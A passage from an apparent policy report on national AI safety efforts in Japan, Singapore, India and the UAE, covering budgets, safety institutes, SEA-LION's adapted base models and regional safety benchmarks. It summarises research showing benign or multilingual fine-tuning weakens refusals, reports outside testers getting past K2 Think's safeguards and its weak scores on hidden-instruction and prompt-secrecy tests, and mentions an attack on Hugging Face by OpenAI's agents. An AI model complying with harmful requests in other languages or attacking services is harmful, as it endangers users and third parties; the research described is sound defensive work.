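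Money is no longer the most obvious obstacle. The institute's supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 was ¥380 million. For fiscal 2025 the government provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it, 23 times as much. At the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses in the same document, that is £44 million, two thirds of the British institute's annual figure. Sixty people can't do £44 million worth of testing, so much of the money will presumably go to contractors and partner laboratories. One planned project, on the safety of robots that work alongside people, goes to the national industrial research institute. The money is also for tests of Japanese-language output, tools for checking AI agents, and preparations for a facility to test frontier models before release.

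A supplementary budget is also temporary. The party committee wanted regular grants from the Cabinet Office and the industry ministry, and in April the government was still considering how to provide them. Testers who could work at an AI company will want to know whether the funding will continue before they take a job at the institute.

The institute's access to frontier models is even less certain. The committee wants developers around the world to commission the institute to test these models before launch. In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic, but its main provisions cover sharing information about evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where AI is going, not access to unreleased models. The Cabinet Office still plans for the institute to evaluate new products from companies with such memoranda, and later to test whether they can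 help with chemical and biological weapons. It made that plan in April. American officials have since asked companies to let US agencies test new models before the British do, and Japan has little reason to expect better treatment than Britain.

### Safety's share of public AI spending

| Country and source of funds | For the safety institute | Total for AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Budget 2024 | C$50 million | C$2.4 billion | 2.1% |
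| Canada, 2026 strategy | C$50 million | C$2.3 billion | 2.2% |
| Japan, fiscal 2025 supplementary budget and economic package | ¥8.8 billion | over ¥400 billion | at most 2.2% |

The close agreement is probably a coincidence. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) gives the C$2.3 billion total, which covers everything from research posts to C$130 million for commercialising research. The Japanese total covers the AI measures in one economic package. Neither total is much of a guide to annual spending, and neither safety figure includes safety work that universities and national laboratories fund from their ordinary budgets, such as the NII's work on its dataset.

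Canada's share rises a lot if one counts LawZero's C$150 million. Together with the institute's new money, that makes C$200 million, or between 8 and 9 percent of the total, whether or not the strategy's C$2.3 billion already included LawZero's money. Japan's share could easily fall. Takaichi promised to invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI over the next few years, and the industry ministry planned to nearly quadruple its funding for chips and AI from April 2026 (Yang, *Japan quadruples chip and physical AI spending, deepens state backing for Rapidus*). If the institute's funding stays at ¥8.8 billion, it will be less than 1 percent of that trillion.

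### The state as a customer

Both governments want safety largely because they want people to use AI. According to Canada's national strategy, half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and the country ranks 42nd of 47 for trust in it. In the English version of its AI plan, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) describes trustworthy AI that will "dispel public anxiety" and make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. Encouraging people to use AI is a respectable reason to test it, but it favours tests that reassure buyers of ordinary products, and the tests that frontier models need may worry them instead.

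Government purchasing also gives Japan a way to make companies test their models without a legal requirement. Japan's 2025 AI legislation imposes no binding duty to evaluate a model, and the institute's guides are only advice. But the government is a very large customer. It planned to open Gennai, its own generative AI platform, to more than 100,000 officials from around May 2026. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* predicts that the rollout will set de facto standards for suppliers in security, record-keeping and how AI fits into office work.

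In such a case, advice becomes compulsory when officials write a guideline into the conditions of a tender. A supplier that can't show the required tests loses the contract, and one that wins is bound by the contract even though the guideline has no legal force. Most suppliers build on someone else's model, so they also have to ask its developer for evidence. As with the European Code of Practice, any improvements the developer makes may then reach its other customers. The only penalty is lost business, and nobody has to prove in court that a model is dangerous.

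This method gets companies into the habit of testing and creates work for testers, but it only affects firms that want government business. A frontier developer with little revenue from Japanese ministries can ignore it, and so can anyone who releases an open-weight model and sells nothing. The tests will also depend on what the government is buying. A ministry buying an assistant for its staff will ask whether it leaks documents or invents regulations, but has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could hack into a power company.

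The supplier usually also does the testing or chooses who does. Officials then need someone who can tell a serious test from an easy one, so they still depend on the institute and its 31 people. The institute is contributing to a certification scheme that the Cabinet Office hopes to have in place by fiscal 2028. If ministries bought only products certified by independent testers, the state would no longer have to rely on suppliers' claims.

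Canada could do much the same. Its strategy includes plans to certify trustworthy AI products and to make the government an anchor customer for Canadian AI companies. Cohere, which already has C$240 million from the government, would be an obvious place to start.

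## Singapore: imported base models and locally made safety tests

AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, develops the country's national language models, called SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). It trained the first models from scratch, then switched to adapting American and Chinese ones, whereas South Korea dropped Naver Cloud for reusing foreign weights. AI Singapore has also helped write some of the most careful safety tests for the region's languages. This makes Singapore a good test of whether a country can import its models and still have its own safety expertise.

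### From Llama to Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron

The government launched SEA-LION in 2023 with a budget of roughly $52 million, according to Chavez. It wanted a sovereign capability in language models, and the developers complained of a "West Coast American bias" in American models. The first SEA-LION models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 980 billion tokens. They were better than GPT-4 at judging sentiment in Southeast Asian languages, but much weaker overall.

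Singapore could not easily close that gap by training alone, which is probably why AI Singapore switched in 2024 to Meta's Llama 3 and continued the model's pre-training on regional text. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that SEA-LION later adopted, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 37 times as many.

*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a third version built on two base models, Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. The team chose Gemma because it did best on multilingual tests, and also credits its larger vocabulary. They used Llama to show that their method worked on a weaker base too. Each model was trained on another 200 billion tokens, of which 55 percent were in Southeast Asian languages, 20 percent were code, and 25 percent were in English to keep the models from forgetting what they already knew. The team then fine-tuned the models on 16.8 million instructions with answers.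 Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models had written 5 million of these in regional languages, so even the Llama version learned partly from Qwen.

In November 2025 AI Singapore released a version of SEA-LION v4 based on Alibaba's Qwen. It had already used Google's models as a base for a year, and v4 also came in a Gemma version, so the break with Meta was less sharp than TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented it. Alibaba provided technical support, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation. Qwen's coverage of 119 languages and dialects was an obvious attraction. *OpenSeal* (2026), which describes another Southeast Asian model, gives the amount of text added to each version of v4.

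AI Singapore's most recent base model is again American. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 but does not explain why the team chose it.

| Version | Base model | Tokens added in continued pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| v1, from 2023 | None | Trained from scratch on 980 billion |
| v2, 2024 | Llama 3 | Amount not given |
| v3, 2024 | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | 200 billion each |
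| v4, 2025 | Gemma 3 and Qwen3 | About 500 billion for Gemma, 100 billion for Qwen |
| v4.5, May 2026 | Qwen3.6 | None, fine-tuning only |
| v4.8, September 2026 | Nemotron 3 | 150 billion for the smaller model, 33.5 billion for the larger |

Adapting a model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Continued pre-training of the larger v4.8 model, which has 120 billion parameters, took about 6,000 chip-hours (just under eight days on 32 Nvidia H200 chips). SK Telecom used at least 1.8 million chip-hours on the same type of chip to pre-train A.X K1. Adaptation raised the larger v4.8 model's score from 49.3 to 63.4 on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own benchmark of regional languages.

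The imported base model still limits what the team can do. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, because changing it would have meant altering other parts of the trained model. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, Nvidia's tokeniser produces about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's earlier one. As a result, less text fits in the model's context window, and the model learns less from each training token, which more data can't fully make up for.

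### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse requests, and they do it by making fairly small changes to weights that already hold everything else the model knows. Further training changes the same weights. If the new examples are all helpful answers to ordinary questions, none of them reward refusing, so the training can weaken the model's tendency to refuse without anyone noticing.

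In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model even on harmless data could make it more likely to answer dangerous requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters, after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code. The effect was worse when the training data included harmful examples.

SEA-LION offers a close parallel. Models learn to follow instructions at about the same stage as they learn to refuse harmful requests, and Ng and colleagues found that continued pre-training had made their models worse at following instructions. By their figures, the Llama version's score on an English instruction test fell from 77 to about 59. They repaired the loss with further fine-tuning and by merging, which combines the weights of several models descended from the same base, and the finished model scored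 80. They report results only for language, conversation and reasoning, so it is unclear whether refusals also fell and whether merging restored them.

A model may also refuse fewer harmful requests in languages other than English. Most examples of refusal are in English, and a model with a weak grasp of another language may not connect a request in it with the English requests it learned to refuse. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, gave a small multilingual model called Tiny Aya Global the same harmful prompts in several languages. Before they changed anything, it refused 71 percent of them in English, 60 percent in Korean and 51 percent in Swahili. Despite the lower refusal rate in Swahili, an automatic safety classifier flagged only 6 or 7 percent of the answers in both English and Swahili, but the classifier was less reliable in Swahili.

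### How large the effect is

The broadest test so far is in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, translated them into eight other languages, including Tagalog, and used them to fine-tune six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Repeat runs and different settings brought the total to 357 models. The team then gave each model 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language used to fine-tune it.

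The results varied by model and language. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model hardly changed in English after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. The smallest Gemma model's compliance with harmful requests often doubled. The smallest Qwen model mostly complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also answered fewer ordinary ones, so the training may have damaged it. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably show which models had become less safe. All the models were small and the main experiment used fairly aggressive training settings, but safety also shifted under milder ones.

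A company that adapts a model for Thai or Tagalog customers and checks it only in English could therefore miss most of the damage. Nikkumbh and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, then tested it on 291 harmful prompts. The share of Korean answers that the classifier flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 percent, with no detectable change in English. The Korean examples didn't cause the rise, which was just as large without them. The flagged share also rose by 11.7 percentage points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese, none of which was in the training data.

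The classifier's figure for Korean was too high. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one training run without knowing which model had written them. All three found a rise, but it was between 6 and 10 points, compared with 14 from the classifier. Nobody made the same check in Thai, Javanese or Vietnamese, so those figures may also be too high.

The researchers also randomly changed the weights by as much as fine-tuning had, and detected no rise in flagged answers. The damage therefore comes from what the model learns, not simply from disturbing its weights.

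None of these figures apply directly to SEA-LION. AI Singapore trains on billions of tokens, uses larger base models and merges the trained models with others, all of which could make the effect larger or smaller. AI Singapore would have to measure the effect in each version of SEA-LION.

### Putting the refusals back

The simplest repair is to mix refusals into the new training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 refusals from the original model. This reduced the Korean rise more than SafeGrad, a method that adjusts each training step to conflict less with the model's refusals. SafeGrad left the Korean rate 4.4 points above where it began. However, mixing in refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

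Developers can instead teach refusal in many languages at once. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports trying this on several open models, including Llama 3.1 and Switzerland's Apertus. The training narrowed the gaps between languages, and languages left out of the training set improved almost as much as those included. This is encouraging for languages like Lao, which have few people available to write examples. But the models often refused more harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, and they became somewhat worse at mathematics.

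Building safety into pre-training is a more durable solution, but a developer that adapts an existing base model can't do this. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares models trained this way with models that learned safety only during fine-tuning. After further training on harmless mathematics data, attacks succeeded nearly four times as often as before on the models that learned safety only during fine-tuning, but barely more often on the others. AI Singapore can at most look for a base model that had safety built into its pre-training.

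AI Singapore has not always used the available repairs. The notes published with its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, from May 2026, warn that the model "has not been aligned for safety", that nobody tested it against adversarial prompts, and that developers who use it should do their own safety training. The model probably still refuses some of the requests that Alibaba trained its base model to refuse, but a hospital or bank that downloads it can't tell how many. The warning is honest and more useful than silence, but it leaves the safety work to users, most of whom are less able to do it than AI Singapore.

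### Tests for the region's languages and taboos

Singapore's record is better on safety tests. Researchers at AI Singapore worked with colleagues in Thailand and at Google on *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the filters that detect harmful prompts and answers. It has 21,640 items in English and seven regional languages. The researchers translated some items from existing English tests and had fluent speakers correct the translations. For the rest, they either asked native speakers to write about 1,338 local subjects or started from lists of things people should not do in each country.

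A translated test would miss the risks of writing about the Thai royal family. Insulting the family has legal consequences in Thailand. Criticising it is legal, but some Thais consider that inappropriate too, and the annotators could not agree on whether such text was safe. An English test would probably treat a joke about a king as ordinary speech, but a Thai user could get into serious trouble if a chatbot wrote one for them.

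Tasawong and colleagues label such cases "sensitive". For the main scores, they count a sensitive prompt as safe and a sensitive answer as harmful. This is cautious, but a company that tuned its filter to the benchmark could block lawful criticism of a monarchy. A locally written test includes local politics as well as local knowledge, and someone has to decide which of the two a filter should enforce.

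They ran 20 models and filters on the public items. Average scores were 5 to 6 points lower in the regional languages than in English, on a 100-point scale, and Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. The average score was about 36 points lower for prompts that depended on local taboos than for general ones. This drop was as large in English as in the regional languages, so translation can't be the main problem. The scoring method may explain some of it, because scores fall when harmful items are rarer, and the taboo set has more sensitive prompts that count as safe. Even so, the filters were usually confident about sensitive cases that had divided human readers.

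The benchmark also offers some evidence on whether adapting a model adds anything relevant to safety. As a filter, the Gemma version of SEA-LION v4 did about as well as Google's original, averaging 84.2 against 83.8 on prompts. When the researchers instructed the SEA-LION model to consider the norms of the country concerned, its score on taboo prompts in regional languages rose by 7.3 points. The same instruction slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and a larger Llama model. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the gain to the Southeast Asian text in SEA-LION's training. That is plausible, but they don't report giving the instruction to the original Gemma, so the gain may come partly from Google's model.

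Other tests and filters are narrower in scope. *Lost in Localization* (2025) describes RabakBench, a safety test of about 5,300 items that includes Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. Amazon's commercial filter scored 71 out of 100 at detecting hateful Singlish text but only 27 at detecting text about self-harm. *SEA-Guard* (2026) goes beyond measuring the problem and presents a filter for Southeast Asia, trained on culturally grounded examples in eight languages.

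AI Singapore has since added SEA-SafeguardBench to SEA-HELM, and its report on v4.8 gives the larger model's scores before and after adaptation. A score of zero means the model did no better than guessing.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 30.4 | 32.3 |
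| Vietnamese | 47.4 | 47.5 |

The large gain in Tamil probably has little to do with safety as such. The model's score for understanding Tamil rose from 18 to 80 at the same time, and a model must understand a request to recognize that it is dangerous. The falls in Filipino and Indonesian are more of a concern, though the table gives no margins of error. The smaller model also scored about 8 points lower in Indonesian and 11 lower in Thai than Nemotron 3 Nano.

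These scores measure whether a model can recognise unsafe text, not whether it would refuse to write it, and a model can do one without the other. SK Telecom's 224 Korean attacks tested refusal, and SEA-LION needs a similar test in each of its languages.

### AI Verify and the safety institute

The government's other testing work concerns the products that companies build with AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the digital sector and helps fund SEA-LION, introduced AI Verify in 2022. Companies can voluntarily use its testing framework and software to check their own systems against principles such as fairness and transparency.

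The authority's 2026 starter kit applies this approach to products built on language models, such as a bank's customer assistant. Testers examine the whole product, including its documents and filters, for problems such as invented answers, leaked data and weakness against hostile prompts. This suits a country that imports its models, because the same base model can be safe in one product and leak private data in another. The approach is much less useful for testing whether the base model could help someone attack a power grid.

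Singapore's AI Safety Institute has been based at Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre since 2024. It researches testing methods, safer model design and ways to identify AI-generated content, and takes part in joint tests with foreign institutes. Like Canada's academic grants, a university base is good for research that takes years, but it gives the institute no power over developers. Schwab and colleagues found that middle powers tend to build the capacity to observe models rather than impose duties on the companies that make them, and Singapore fits this pattern.

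### What an adapter can and cannot learn

A team that has a model's weights can do most of what safety testing requires. It can run the same attacks on the base model and on its own adapted version to see in which languages safety got worse. It can also undo part of its own training to find out when the harm began, study the model's internal activity, and try several repairs. Nikkumbh and colleagues, a team of three at Purdue University, did much of this with a base model they had not trained, and learned things about it that its users would want to know.

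Relying on an imported base model limits AI Singapore's ability to explain why its own model behaves as it does. Suppose a version of SEA-LION based on Qwen gave evasive answers about territorial claims in the South China Sea. AI Singapore could measure the evasion in seven languages and perhaps train it away. But without the original data and training records, it could not tell whether Alibaba had trained the model to be evasive, left out certain texts, or simply reproduced what was on the web. It also could not rule out a hidden trigger or check whether its test questions were already in the base model's training data. How much a developer adapting a base model can find out depends on what the supplier publishes.

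AI Singapore has used base models from four companies in under three years, which protects it if one of them stops publishing weights. Its tests and regional data still work after each change. But changing suppliers also makes what it has learned about a particular base model's weaknesses less likely to remain useful, because model families respond to the same training in different and sometimes opposite ways, as Hawkins and colleagues found.

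The claim that a country can import the model and own the safety expertise is therefore mostly right about testing but wrong about where a model's behaviour comes from. Singapore can write its own safety tests for its region, and it could hardly have bought such tests abroad. It has done less to apply that skill to its own models. AI Singapore released v4.5 without adversarial testing even though it already had the weights, the chips and access to people who speak the region's languages, so the foreign base model did not prevent that testing.

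## India: many national projects and a distributed safety institute

Singapore has one main family of national models and several careful safety tests. India has many more national projects but much less evidence of safety testing. CNAS had counted 11 Indian projects by mid-2026, more than in any other country in its index. India added four computing programmes in the first half of that year, and is one of the few places with programmes in computing, models and data.

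### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

The government's flagship programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion; a crore is ten million) for five years. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) includes the budget breakdown that the IT ministry (MeitY) gave Parliament.

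| Part of the Mission | ₹ crore over five years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, including Indian models | 1,971 | 19.0% |
| Startup finance | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 200 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 103 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

The safety budget is about $2.5 million over five years, a fifth of what the Mission sets aside for overheads. In Canada and Japan, the safety institute's share of comparable AI packages was around 2 percent. The Indian figure excludes any safety work that universities or model developers pay for themselves, but it is still very small. Chips under the Mission cost about ₹115 an hour each to hire, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), so the entire safety budget would rent the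 Mission's 38,000 chips for about two days.

Those 38,000 chips are the Mission's clearest success, since it originally aimed for 10,000. Private companies buy the chips and rent them out, and the government subsidises users. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports over ₹1,100 crore in subsidies, more than 85 percent of which went to developers of Indian generative models, including Sarvam and BharatGen. It describes this money as disbursed, but the Mission expected to spend only about ₹819 crore in total by March 2026, so some of the subsidy was probably approved but not yet paid.

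The Mission has also spent far less than it planned. The government later revised its budget for the year to March 2026 from ₹2,000 crore down to ₹800 crore. The ₹1,200 crore difference is nearly 60 times the five-year safety budget, so a shortage of money can't explain why safety gets so little.

### Sarvam and BharatGen

Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, has both adapted a foreign model and trained its own. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* lists two of its early releases, Sarvam 1 from 2024 and Sarvam-M from 2025. Sarvam 1 was the company's own small model, while Sarvam-M was a model from the French company Mistral that Sarvam trained further for Indian languages. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. Like SK Telecom, it can now decide what goes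 into the pre-training data, which it could not do with Mistral's model. AI Singapore moved in the opposite direction, from its own small models to imported ones.

The Department of Science and Technology launched BharatGen, a publicly funded project, in September 2024 to build an open-source model for India's many languages and reduce reliance on foreign models. Its Param2 model appeared at the same summit. In November 2026 the government launched Chariot-1, a set of models that another company developed under the Mission (IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026)).

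There is much less evidence about whether these models are safe. In its summary for Parliament of the Mission's first year, MeitY listed four model developers, including Sarvam, and eight safety projects, but did not link the projects to the developers. It gave no safety results for the models and named no outside body that would test them. CNAS's account of Sarvam and Param2 contains no test results either. These omissions are only weak evidence that the developers did no testing themselves, since a developer may report its safety work late, as SK Telecom did with its safety training. Still, neither account would help an Indian hospital or ministry choose between Sarvam and Param2 on safety.

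The government could require testing without passing a law by making it a condition of receiving subsidised chips, as South Korea could. It could soon require testing through procurement too. In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government would draw up a list of approved companies to make sure central and state government departments use AI safely. Only companies on the list could bid for those departments' AI projects. If companies had to pass a test in several Indian languages to get on the list, the test would apply across a very large public sector at once.

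### An institute made up of projects

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. India chose a "hub and spoke" design. The Mission hosts the hub, and universities, research bodies and companies join by taking on projects, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. The institute is supposed to do research based on Indian data and suited to India's languages and society. MeitY also wants it to form partnerships with foreign safety institutes and help design common standards.

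Official accounts differ on whether the institute exists yet. MeitY told the parliamentary committee at one point that it had launched the institute, and at another that the institute was "being established". New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it in March as already at work. But in October Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said that the number of safety projects would grow once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). An opinion article that month was titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. So 20 months after the announcement, India had a set of grants under the institute's name but had not formally constituted the institute.

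This probably explains why it is hard to identify anyone in charge. In describing the institute to Parliament, MeitY has given its purpose and future partners but no director or staff count. For now Shrivastava, who is also a senior MeitY official, speaks for the safety work. The Mission seems short of permanent experts. ThePrint's opinion article *India's AI Mission is flying blind without technocrats* (2026) criticizes it for not having permanent staff in its technical roles. The article is about the Mission as a whole, but the institute it hosts could easily have the same problem. That would matter because a network of university projects needs experts at its center, at least to judge the quality of the results.

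The Mission has chosen 13 safety projects in two rounds, about half of the 25 tools and frameworks it originally planned. The first call drew over 2,000 responses, and the Mission picked eight. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur is trying to make open generative models unlearn chosen material while damaging their other abilities as little as possible (Press Information Bureau). IIT Roorkee is creating artificial data to correct biased datasets, and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur is studying bias in healthcare. Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that lets the public help audit algorithms.

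The second round, in October 2025, added five more projects. Three are about detecting deepfakes. One of these also looks for forged signatures and has a state forensic department as a partner. Another project examines gender bias in language models that advise farmers. The last is Anvil, a tool for attacking and evaluating generative AI systems, which a private company is developing with the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad (Press Information Bureau (2025)).

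Most of this research would be useful to an Indian court, clinic or farmer, but only a few of the projects, chiefly Anvil and the work on unlearning, resemble what the British institute does. Neither of those two is designed to measure how much a model could help someone attack a bank.

The projects have delivered little that outsiders can judge. The parliamentary committee asked about progress on four of the first eight. In its reply, printed in March 2026, more than a year after the Mission announced the projects, MeitY described only one result, an early method from IIT Roorkee for balancing training data across groups of people. Research takes time, and some teams may have published papers that the ministry didn't mention, but the ministry had good reason to list whatever it could.

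Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, is harsher. He told a conference in October that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark". His university takes part in two of the projects, so he knows the programme well. Taken literally, his claim may go too far, because researchers have begun to make safety datasets for Indian languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents one, along with a filter that detects harmful prompts and answers. In one set of results, the filter judged English answers correctly 87 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for Hindi and 79 percent for Kannada. Vatsa's claim is more plausible if he means a shared test that developers routinely use and report, as they do with the big American benchmarks.

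### Guidelines without penalties

The government published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They set out seven principles and a "techno-legal" approach, which means building safeguards into the technology as well as relying on law. They also provide for three new bodies: the AI Governance Group, an expert committee on technology and policy, and the safety institute (Press Information Bureau).

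The guidelines recommend testing AI systems for risks and having a person approve critical actions. For example, an AI agent at an electricity company could prepare an order to disconnect a customer, but an employee would have to confirm it. Requiring approval is sensible, but it works only if the employee has the time and information to disagree, and someone who has to confirm 500 orders a day will soon stop reading them.

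None of this is binding. Developers face no fine for ignoring the guidelines, and the safety institute has no power to demand a model. In April, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that a new inter-ministerial group would push for a single legal framework covering companies that develop language models. In October, Vaishnaw promised to publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, although he expected industry to do most of the regulating. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

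India has some binding rules for companies that use AI. The securities regulator makes the firms it supervises solely responsible for the output of their AI tools, even those bought from someone else. Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern in other middle powers, where binding duties mostly fall on users, buyers and platforms. An Indian stockbroker therefore has a good reason to test an American model before relying on it, but no right to inspect its internal workings or see its developer's test results.

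The government is much stricter about imported hardware. Since 2020 the power ministry has required imported equipment for the electricity grid to be tested at ministry-approved laboratories in India for malware and other hidden weaknesses. Hidden behaviour in a language model is harder to find than malware, and no laboratory could certify that a model has none. But the rule is a useful precedent because it shows that India is willing to make foreign suppliers submit to testing in the country when it considers a system critical.

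### Local harms and imported models

Many Indian officials think the country should focus on harms in its own languages and public services and leave frontier risks to the countries that build frontier models. In September, IT ministry sources told the news agency PTI that calls for a pause in AI development were mostly about frontier models, while India was mainly developing applications for its own people (Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026)). When India was still debating whether to have a safety institute, some of the people Carnegie Endowment (2024) consulted already considered access to computing at least as important as safety, which they saw as a British and American concern.

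The case for putting local harms first is strong. Officials in the state of Assam use an AI-based attendance app in schools. According to MeitY, the app has identified and removed 400,000 "ghost students", pupils who existed only on paper, which saves money on school meals, uniforms and textbooks. If 1 percent of them were real, 4,000 children lost their place on the register, and no foreign institute is going to check MeitY's figure. Safety training in English also carries over unreliably to other languages, and few testers abroad could write a convincing attack in Marathi. A small budget is enough for this kind of work.

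But Indians also use frontier models from abroad. MeitY lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta among the Mission's partners, and the state of Telangana is working with Meta to bring generative AI into government services. A model can also harm India without being used there, since a criminal anywhere can use one to attack an Indian bank. Shrivastava himself cited Claude Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as reasons why India urgently needs guardrails. If advanced models are now delaying the ministry's consultation paper, the ministry can hardly leave them to other countries to deal with.

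India doesn't need to copy the British institute to deal with this. A cyber range test produces much the same result in London as in Mumbai, so India could rely on foreign results for many dangerous abilities, provided other governments share them and India has staff who can interpret them. India will have to do most testing in Indian languages itself, because hardly anyone else will. At the February summit, companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact commitments promised to evaluate their models in more languages and to work with local experts. But they can choose the languages, tests and models, and the promise is mainly about how well the models perform.

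Local and frontier risks partly overlap, so India need not always choose between them. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in English may agree when asked in Kannada, and the attack would work just as well in any country. Indian testers are better placed than almost anyone to find such failures, and the companies' promise to work with local experts gives them a reason to ask for access. The safety institute could make this its first job, but it would need a few permanent staff to rerun the tests whenever a new model comes out.

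## The United Arab Emirates and Switzerland: national models built by research institutes

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Switzerland, research institutes rather than companies built the best-known national models. Both countries are small and wealthy, but the UAE has invested far more in AI. The Swiss universities have published much more about their model's safety, along with nearly everything they used to make it.

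### Falcon and K2 Think

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trains the Falcon models from scratch. In September 2023 it released the weights of its largest, Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 50% more than SK Telecom planned for A.X K1 two years later. The UAE therefore gained early experience in pre-training large models. In its notes for users, the institute warned that Falcon 180B would repeat stereotypes common on the web, and advised anyone deploying it in production to add guardrails. AI Singapore later left much the same work to users of SEA-LION v4.5.

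K2 Think comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi. Cheng, Fan and colleagues built the first version from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model, as they describe in *K2-Think* (2025). They chose it because nobody had tuned it for reasoning, so they could see what their own methods added. The first version beat some much larger open models at competition mathematics. They planned to use the same methods on the university's own base models later, and K2 Think V2 is built on one of these.

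The team built K2 Think by fine-tuning Qwen on worked solutions and general chat, then using reinforcement learning on about 92,000 problems with checkable answers. The problems covered six fields, including mathematics, code and science, but not safety. The fine-tuning data had no safety category either, so K2 Think probably learned its refusals from the model that wrote its fine-tuning examples.

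The developers then tested K2 Think on 23 public safety benchmarks, using 100 cases from each. A score of 1 means every answer was safe.

| Area | Average score | Lowest score on a single benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.83 | 0.49, on physical dangers |
| Staying safe through a conversation | 0.89 | 0.73, on a set of disputed dialogues |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 | 0.35, on keeping its instructions secret |
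| Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | 0.72 | 0.37, on instructions hidden in other text |

Cheng and colleagues call the overall average of 0.75 a solid baseline, which seems generous for a model that scored 0.47 on refusing to help with cyberattacks. With 100 cases, a score near the middle of the scale could be off by about ten points either way, but that wouldn't change that judgment. The team gives no safety scores for other models, so readers can't tell whether K2 Think was better or worse than its competitors. Outside testers got past its safeguards soon after the release. The developers had partly reported this kind of weakness themselves and said they were working to fix it.

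The university has its own safety researchers. Haonan Li and Xudong Han helped write both the K2 Think paper and Do-Not-Answer, one of the 23 benchmarks, on which the model scored 0.88. All 23 measure how K2 Think responds to hostile or risky prompts. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals, and none of the benchmarks measure how much it could then help an attacker.

### Emirati money and state authority

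The UAE and Japan together account for nearly two thirds of publicly disclosed investment in sovereign AI, according to CNAS. That figure combines announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so it is a poor guide to what either country has paid. A $3.54 billion cloud service for the Abu Dhabi government is already running, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a system supplied by the American company Oracle. The $3.54 billion is about eleven times what Britain has allotted to its AI Security Institute for four years.

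In June 2026 the UAE created a federal AI authority. At the end of July, Emirati developers still had no legal duty to evaluate their models, since Schwab and colleagues found such a duty only in the European Union. The state could have its own models tested without a law, because it funds the institutes that build them and could ask for an independent test before each release. Finding a tester who doesn't work for the builders may be harder. Cheng and colleagues mention no outside tester, public or private, in their account of the K2 Think tests.

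### Apertus and what full openness allows

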